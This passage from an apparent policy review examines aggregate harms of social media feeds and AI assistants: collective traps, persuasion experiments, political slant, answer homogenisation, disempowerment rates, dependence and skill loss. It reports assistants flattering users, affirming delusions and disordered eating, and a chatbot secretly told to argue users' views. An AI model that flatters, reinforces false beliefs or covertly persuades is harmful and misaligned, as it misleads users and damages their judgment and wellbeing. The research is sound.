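Trials with teenagers have run into the problem Felton describes. In interviews published by the British government as *Social media intervention research 2026*, 13- to 17-year-olds who had tried restrictions on social media said they felt isolated, particularly because their peers had no such restrictions. Interviews cannot measure how common or large this effect is. A trial in the ISRCTN registry of health studies, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, randomly assigned whole schools to an app that helps pupils cut down together.

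### The collective trap

Kahn's railway travellers chose every trip freely, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to keep the railway. Similarly, people who spend two hours a day on TikTok seem to have decided that it is worth their time, but that doesn't show whether they want the platform to exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*) asked more than 1,000 American college students both about their own use of TikTok and Instagram and about whether they wanted the platforms to exist.

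The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate the app alone for four weeks. They then asked how much the students would need if the other participants at their university had been offered money to deactivate too. Finally, they asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants to deactivate together. The answers could determine real payments and deactivations, so students had a reason to be honest.

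| Current users' answers for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to quit when others have been offered money too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for all participants to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for all to quit | 60% | 46% |

It is consistent to want $55 to quit TikTok while everyone else stays on it and to be willing to pay $24 to remove it from the whole campus. If a campus without TikTok has a value of zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user. Being the only one without it is $55 worse, or −$79. The average user therefore keeps the app but would prefer that nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

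An assessor who looked at one user at a time would record a benefit of $55, even though the app's existence causes an average loss of $24. Non-users lose too. In a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same economists report that 83% of students who did not use TikTok would pay something for a campus-wide deactivation. When the researchers asked users who wished the platforms didn't exist why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

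The experiment is good evidence about these students' preferences, since the same person gave different answers when only the scenario changed. It did not measure harm to attention. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may value the apps more. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance that a mass deactivation would happen at about 45%, so some may have answered casually.

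Some students may also have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which students wanted to keep even on the collective question. That result is some evidence against this explanation, but few people resent map apps. The trap is also weak evidence about ranking, because students could fear missing out on a chronological feed just as much.

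Removing one platform might not give people their time back either. In January 2025, when a US ban on TikTok looked likely, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025) asked 900 young users how much they would need to be paid to give up another app. If only they left TikTok, users did not, on balance, value Snapchat more. If a ban removed TikTok for everyone, the share who valued Snapchat more exceeded the share who valued it less by 14.8 percentage points.

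In a separate challenge, more than 800 University of Chicago students cut their use of TikTok and Instagram together. For every ten minutes they gave up, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps, compared with about one to four minutes in earlier studies of people who quit alone. The challenge had no control group, so this result is only suggestive. Bursztyn and Gentzkow also own shares in NOMO, which supplied data for the study and whose app the schools in the registered trial used.

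### How publishers and politicians adapt to ranking

In the invented country, the whole effect came from newspapers and politicians who turned to anger because it spread. Evidence that real newspapers and politicians do this is mostly indirect. Felton suggests that news outlets may publish more negative stories because people share them more, and cites several studies in support. But Felton offers this as one way a trial might miss an effect, and does not estimate the effect's size.

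The best-known account from politicians comes from internal Facebook documents that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. Facebook had changed its ranking in 2018 to favour posts that drew comments and reshares. A Polish party's social media team told the company that the party's posts had since gone from about half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. This account is suggestive at best, because a party has an interest in blaming someone else for its tone and nobody can observe what it would have posted under the old ranking.

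Evidence about ordinary users who post is a little firmer. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* reports that feedback from viewers on LinkedIn influenced what creators did. This finding supports the first step of the argument, that people adjust what they make to the response it gets. It does not show that creators become more hostile, or that newspapers and parties react the same way.

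Hardly any experiment could settle the matter. A newspaper prints the same article for readers in the treatment and control groups, so a user-level trial can't detect the effect of changes to the article. Randomising schools doesn't help either, because pupils everywhere read the same national news. Felton concludes that researchers would need a substantial part of a country's population to quit. Adaptation could also reduce harm, for instance if widespread use put pressure on platforms to remove dangerous content. Critics have the weakest evidence for the most plausible way feeds could polarise a country without the effect appearing in user-level experiments.

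### Simulated users

Researchers can rerun a simulated society as often as they like. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a simple platform with 500 users. Each user had a profile based on a respondent to a US election survey, and a language model decided what they posted and reposted and whom they followed. Over 10,000 steps, users mostly followed people from their own party, and the top 10% of accounts came to have about 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

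Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their chronological version tests this better than their basic platform, which had something like a recommendation algorithm because it filled half of each user's timeline with highly reposted posts from strangers. Removing that feature reduced inequality in follower counts from 0.83 to 0.51, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same number of followers) to 1 (one account has them all). Users still followed their own side, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. So in this simulation, engagement ranking caused much of the inequality but not the division into camps.

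Five other changes brought modest improvements or none. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced partisan users' advantage but concentrated attention on fewer posts.

These results show what could happen under the model's rules and suggest what might happen on real platforms. Larooij and Törnberg call them a starting point, because language models have their own biases and nobody has a reliable way to check such a simulation against reality. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) cites other findings that simulated people's answers vary less than real people's and can change when researchers repeat a test.

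Li and colleagues ran a larger simulation, with 13,835 simulated users reading real posts from X. Moving two news posts to the top of a 40-post feed raised the share of reactions that went to news from 1.1% to 40.8%. Adding two at random positions raised it only to 7.6%. An experiment on people found an effect in the same direction for adding news, but the researchers did not check the effect of moving news to the top against human behavior. The model processed each feed all at once, whereas people scroll and stop, so it may respond to position differently.

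Simulating many users does not by itself reveal group effects. Li and colleagues' program filled each feed at random from a fixed pool of posts, so users had few ways to influence one another. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, users did shape each other's timelines, but they reacted to headlines from a fixed collection, so the news could not become angrier as anger spread.

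## How assistants may shift opinion and make ideas more alike

The third premise is also about assistants, which could harm a population by moving many people's opinions in one direction or by making what they write and think more alike.

### How far the lessons from feeds carry over

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes feeds and assistants as running the same loop. The system observes a user, infers something about them, adapts what it presents and observes the response. A feed infers interests from clicks and pauses, then chooses among other people's posts. An assistant takes in whatever the user tells it, including worries and plans, and can ask for more. It can then write an answer to the user's latest objection.

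In their paper, Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and Huan Liu suggest that the loop may be tighter in assistants. Assistants generate new text, interpret what users say in words, may store memories between sessions and help with many parts of life at once. What a user says about a quarrel could therefore affect later advice about shopping. They call this a hypothesis about design and do not claim to have compared the size of the effects.

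Findings about feeds also need care when applied to assistants. A feed can show an angry political post to someone who opened the app for holiday photos, whereas an assistant normally discusses politics only when the user brings it up. An assistant also shows no posts from other users, so nobody can gain an audience there by being angry. It can still affect people other than the user when someone repeats its answers or publishes text it helped to write, but user-level experiments should miss less of an assistant's effect than of a feed's.

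One model also answers everyone, so a slant in a popular assistant could push all its users the same way instead of cancelling out.

### What one conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, then compared participants' opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that Lin's chatbots promoted Kamala Harris or Donald Trump to more than 2,300 Americans in 2024, and rival candidates to 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025.

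*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Study | Shift in opinion after one conversation (0–100 scale) | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 8.3 points with a simple instruction to persuade; 10.6 with an instruction to use facts | 36–42% after one month, for one model |
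| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris; Harris voters 1.5 towards Trump; about 10 among opposition voters in Canada and Poland | About a third after one month, in the US |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

These effects are large compared with that of political advertising, which changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

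The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2026 experiments, AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

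Giving a model personal information about the participant helped much less, adding only 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point. This is some evidence against the idea that assistants become far more influential when they know more about the user, but it comes from single conversations rather than months of stored memories.

Persuasion can change behaviour too. Participants who talked to an AI about the charity Save the Children gave, on average, 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who talked to professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

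The effect on opinions faded more slowly, but about 85% of it was gone after a median of ten months. If the remaining effects of separate conversations add up, about seven conversations that old would shift a person's opinions as much as one new conversation.

All these experiments measure the effects of persuasive conversations that researchers recruited people to have. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them.

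### Slanted writing assistants

A writing assistant can influence people without openly arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that they were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph favouring that side. Their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction.

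*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern among 2,582 people who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. The shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants did not notice the slant in the suggestions. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings before or after the task did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments.

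These results show that influence can be covert and substantial, at least in a survey taken straight after the writing. But the researchers had deliberately slanted the assistants and chosen the subject. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that many people using one slanted model could shift a whole population's position on a policy. That would depend on how often they write about the policy, and subjects such as the death penalty do not come up in most emails.

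### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a persuasive assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with many of ChatGPT's features and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups.

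For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to do this whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other participants used the chatbot without this instruction, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

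Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions in the intended direction by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Covert argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

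The hidden instruction failed partly because it rarely applied. The researchers had chosen basic income because few people hold firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group never encountered basic income.

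Rarity explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert argument shifted the opinions of people who received it by only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions shifted no further. A passing mention may be too short to persuade. The sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

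The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. A company that pushed opinions harder would risk losing more users. Outsiders could also catch the company by regularly asking the model the same questions, which they cannot do with a personalised feed.

The nudges in this experiment were weak, but some users still noticed them, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. This is fairly strong evidence that small nudges don't simply add up over time. The experiment also shows why it is a mistake to estimate the total effect by multiplying the shift from one arranged conversation by the number of people who use assistants.

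A one-point shift could still tip a close vote, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If half of an electorate opposed a proposal, and a chatbot used by all of these opponents won over one in every hundred of them, the margin would move by one percentage point. However, the true effect may be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election. The effect could also be larger under other conditions, because they used a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train the model to persuade. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend with an assistant.

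A smaller test within the same project suggests that a chatbot's slant can pose a greater risk when the user is already talking about the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which took a positive view with some people and a balanced one with others. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

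Political conversations are a small share of people's conversations with assistants. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, of American users' conversations in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, but almost 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about thirty political ones a year. In practice, these conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, whose opinions are the hardest to change.

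### The political slant assistants already have

Assistants can have a slant even without a hidden instruction. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated leading models' answers to 200 questions taken from Reddit users. For every model except Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, liberals on average approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. The lean varied by issue, and on a few issues most models leaned conservative.

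The size of the slant depends on how researchers measure it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites an audit in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. It cites another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

Few people ask an assistant to fill in a questionnaire, so *IssueBench* (2025) uses 2.49 million realistic requests for help writing about 212 issues. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that Röttger and colleagues found the positions models take in such texts to be close to those of US Democrats.

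However, users do not all receive the same slant. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models reduce their liberal bias when the prompt identifies the user as conservative. This weakens Lund's picture of a language model giving a whole population broadly similar answers. But a model that adjusts to each user's politics may be flattering the user.

These audits measure what models write but not how it affects readers. A conservative who expects an assistant to be liberal may discount its answers, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased. An unplanned slant would probably move opinion on any single issue less than the deliberate campaign on basic income did. But it covers many issues at once and has no end date, and an eight-week experiment on one policy cannot measure the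 combined effect.

### When assistants inform or moderate

Changing people's opinions is not harmful in itself, and some of the best-supported effects of chatbots are beneficial. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average 0.45 standard deviations. Waldron reports that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments themselves seem to have persuaded them.

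Assistants can also make arguments between people less bitter. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested messages during divisive political conversations online. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their policy positions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds that on Reddit, language models move the two sides' positions further apart but reduce hostility between them.

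If small harms across millions of users count, so do these benefits, and the same caution applies to both. In the trials on conspiracy theories, researchers arranged the conversations in advance. Outside a trial, someone who believes in a conspiracy may never ask an assistant to argue against it.

### How similar the models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied whether models give varied answers to questions with no single right answer. They put 100 requests from real users to each of 25 models, 50 times per request, and scored how similar the answers were. On their scale, unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical ones score 1.

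For 79% of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, and models from rival companies used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Switching to another assistant may therefore bring less variety than a user expects.

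*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore scored pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical score was 0.70 to 0.72.

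Some of the effect remained, as pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found a river in 80% of the metaphors for time that they collected from newer models, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be reproducing a human habit. To find out, researchers need human answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting some online but left them out of their results because they suspected language models had written most of them.

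*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who gave people and models standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), the best simulation of a varied group of people produced metaphors only 75% as diverse as those from real people.

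Language models sometimes use more varied vocabulary than people. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used the most varied vocabulary when completing sentences, but one model, set to produce more random output, surpassed them in word association.

### Better individual work, narrower range

Assistants can improve each person's work while making people's work less varied overall. Suppose ten people write stories about the sea and think of ten different plots, most of them mediocre. An assistant then offers each of them a better plot, but chooses from only four. Every story improves, but the ten stories now share four plots. An assessor who judged each use separately would record ten improvements and miss the loss of variety.

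Experiments have found that using a language model can make people's ideas and writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an early experiment, published by Doshi and Hauser in 2024, in which access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar to each other. It also cites Anderson and colleagues, who found that people who used a language model to generate ideas felt more productive, but their ideas became more alike as a group. Padmakumar and He found a similar loss of variety in argumentative essays.

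A narrower range of ideas matters most when a society needs the best of many attempts, as in research or design. Suppose 100 teams work on a problem, and the quality of their solutions follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best solution will typically score about 75. If an assistant raises the average to 55 but halves the standard deviation, the best will typically score only about 68. This example assumes that similar ideas also have similar quality, and that the assistant cannot find an outstanding solution itself. If it could, everyone might gain.

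Evidence from outside these experiments suggests that writing is converging more in style than in ideas. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that research abstracts now show weaker traces of their authors' native languages. The traces faded further when a model rewrote all the abstracts, but this exaggerates the current effect because many researchers write without a model or use one only for parts of a text. Some authors who write in a second language may be glad to lose those traces.

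Companies could probably make their assistants' answers less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A user who writes such an instruction changes only their own results, but a company could add one for all its users.

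## Reliance on assistants and rare severe cases

Reviewers who check an assistant's answers one at a time can miss two kinds of harm. Some harms are so rare that a sample may contain none, but still affect thousands of people. Others develop over months as a person comes to depend on the assistant, even though each answer looks acceptable.

### Rates in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They studied what they call disempowerment, in which an assistant leads someone to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that are not their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for these outcomes. An assistant that tells a user "you're right about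 the government plot" creates severe potential for false beliefs, whether or not the user acts on it.

To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

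Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Including moderate cases, the combined rate for all three types was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in software development. Claude seldom invented falsehoods in these cases and more often agreed with something the user already suspected, such as persecution by relatives or intelligence services.

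Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%, for instance by sending a partner a message written by Claude, which they regretted at once. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice do not always tell the assistant.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rates for people instead of conversations, giving the share of weekly users who show signs of a crisis or of unusual attachment to ChatGPT. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million.

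| Sign | Published rate | Multiplied out |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs (Claude) | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 a day, at 100 million conversations a day |
| Distorted belief already adopted (Claude) | 0.048% of conversations | 48,000 a day |
| Action against the user's own values (Claude) | 0.018% of conversations | 18,000 a day |
| Possible psychosis or mania (ChatGPT) | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 people a week |
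| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (ChatGPT) | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
| Heightened emotional attachment (ChatGPT) | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |

The daily totals are for an imaginary chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day and whose users and answers resemble Claude's. Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to vary widely between companies.

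The two sets of figures also measure different things. Anthropic's rates for false beliefs depend partly on what the assistant wrote, while OpenAI's rates describe the user's state, regardless of how well ChatGPT responded. Many of those 1.2 million people would have been suicidal even without ChatGPT, and some may have found a helpline through it. The total is therefore the number of people for whom a bad answer could be dangerous, not the number ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI's rows can't be added together, because the same person can appear in more than one.

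OpenAI's rates are now more than a year old, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on them for evidence on emotional attachment. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of a trend for Claude. They rated over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 to which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025. But the kinds of users who rate conversations may have changed. Users also have fewer basic mistakes to complain about as models improve, so emotional conversations could make up more of the sample without becoming more common overall.

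### What false positives do to the totals

Software that searches for rare cases also flags people who are not cases, such as a novelist asking about a suicidal character. Let *p* be the true share of users in crisis, *s* the share of those users that the software catches, and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Then:

Reported rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose 0.02% of 800 million users (160,000 people) show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software catches 90% of them (144,000) but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else (about 400,000). The reported rate would be 0.068%, almost exactly OpenAI's 0.07%, but nearly three-quarters of the flagged users would be false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 0.07% of users, the reported rate would match OpenAI's even if there were no real cases.

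OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote that compares it to testing for a rare disease, but does not give a false-positive rate that outsiders could use to correct the totals. Having people read every flagged conversation would help, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

A bigger sample would not correct the model's rating mistakes. The 95% interval for distorted beliefs that Claude users had already adopted is only 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts for sampling error and not for those mistakes. A rating that is one level too high can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Cases can also be undercounted, because the first filter missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations in tests. The totals in the table are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

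Comparisons over time are more reliable if the software and its error rate stay the same, but false positives still make percentage changes look smaller than they are. In the example, a 50% rise in true cases would appear as a rise of only about 13%.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April.

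A single flattering answer is often hard for a reviewer to fault. If an assistant calls someone's plan to open a café a great idea, it may be right. The fault becomes visible only when the assistant praises every other plan too, so people can't learn from its praise whether their plans are good.

The cause was also a combination of parts that looked harmless. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had made several changes to training, including a reward for answers that users gave a thumbs up. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Standard tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

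Some answers, however, were unacceptable on their own. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. A tester could also have found the milder pattern without millions of conversations, by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and checking whether the model agreed with the narrator both times. After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests. The episode is better evidence of a gap in one company's testing than of a harm that only a count across users could reveal.

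The behaviour was not confined to one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post chosen, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

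Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers measured these intentions right after the chat and did not check who later apologised. In a separate experiment with invented conflicts, believing the advice came from an AI rather than a human made no significant difference. A duty to tell users they are talking to an AI, like the one in Article 50, would therefore probably not help.

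Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to return to the model that gave them. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude conversations with potential for disempowerment received more thumbs up than average. A company that trains on such ratings could accidentally reward the behaviour. But when the researchers used one of Anthropic's scoring models, trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick answers, the rate of disempowering answers barely changed.

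### Dependence over weeks

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most had twelve conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, and the rest had none. People with the sycophantic model were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They still preferred advice from friends and family, but by a margin 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's.

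The two groups were similar on many other outcomes, including how much time they spent with other people, how well understood they felt by them, how humble they were about their own opinions, and their emotional well-being. The preference for advice from the AI appeared early and then persisted, which does not suggest that it would have kept growing. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

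That experiment compared kinds of assistant, and the evidence on how much people use one is weaker. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and people whose lives were getting worse may have talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the fall could be an effect of ChatGPT or of the season.

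Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the topic and whether people typed or spoke, and the results were small and mixed. People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less dependent on the chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study, links sustained use to slightly lower well-being but finds no direct link between initial use and later well-being.

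### Loss of skill

Randomised trials have found clearer effects on skills, though mostly over minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final three problems, compared with 77% for the others. The first experiment found a gap of 17 percentage points, but it excluded people who solved too few early problems, and weak participants with an assistant could pass that check by copying its answers.

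The loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who had no assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so some may have stopped trying when the assistant was removed.

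Other trials have found no loss, or even a gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants access to an assistant and later tested everyone without it under supervision. Access raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among people who asked for explanations. In a trial by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

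An assessor who watched only people's work with AI would overestimate how well they could do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people scored higher with AI than they did afterwards without it.

The best-known evidence from professional work comes from colonoscopies. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study at several medical centres that had introduced an AI tool. When working without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. A drop of that size would matter to patients. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or the mix of patients, or from longer trends. It proposes introducing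 such tools to teams in random order, so that researchers can compare teams that have used them for different lengths of time.

### Which of these harms a per-use tier could catch

A dangerous answer to a suicidal user is a serious harm to one identifiable person, and someone assessing single uses could look for it by writing difficult test conversations. OpenAI uses more than 1,000 such conversations for suicide and self-harm, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* adds tests for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance. A regulator could also test features such as the failed warnings to parents reported in Chakarian (2026), *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

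The AI Act's high-risk tier misses these cases mainly because it classifies systems by their intended purpose. Nobody sells a general-purpose assistant as a crisis counsellor, and emotional support is not among the uses listed in Annex III. Legislators could cover these cases without adding up harms across users. They would need the number of users only to decide what failure rate to allow, since a regulator might reasonably demand a lower rate from a more widely used app.

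Dependence and loss of skill mostly build up within individual users, so an assessor would need to study users over a long period but would not need to count cases across them. Developers have had little reason to run such studies. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health. They suggest there are so few because these harms develop across conversations, which makes them hard to test for, and because companies prioritize risks the law already covers. If they are right about the second reason, leaving a harm out of the risk tiers also makes evidence about it scarcer.

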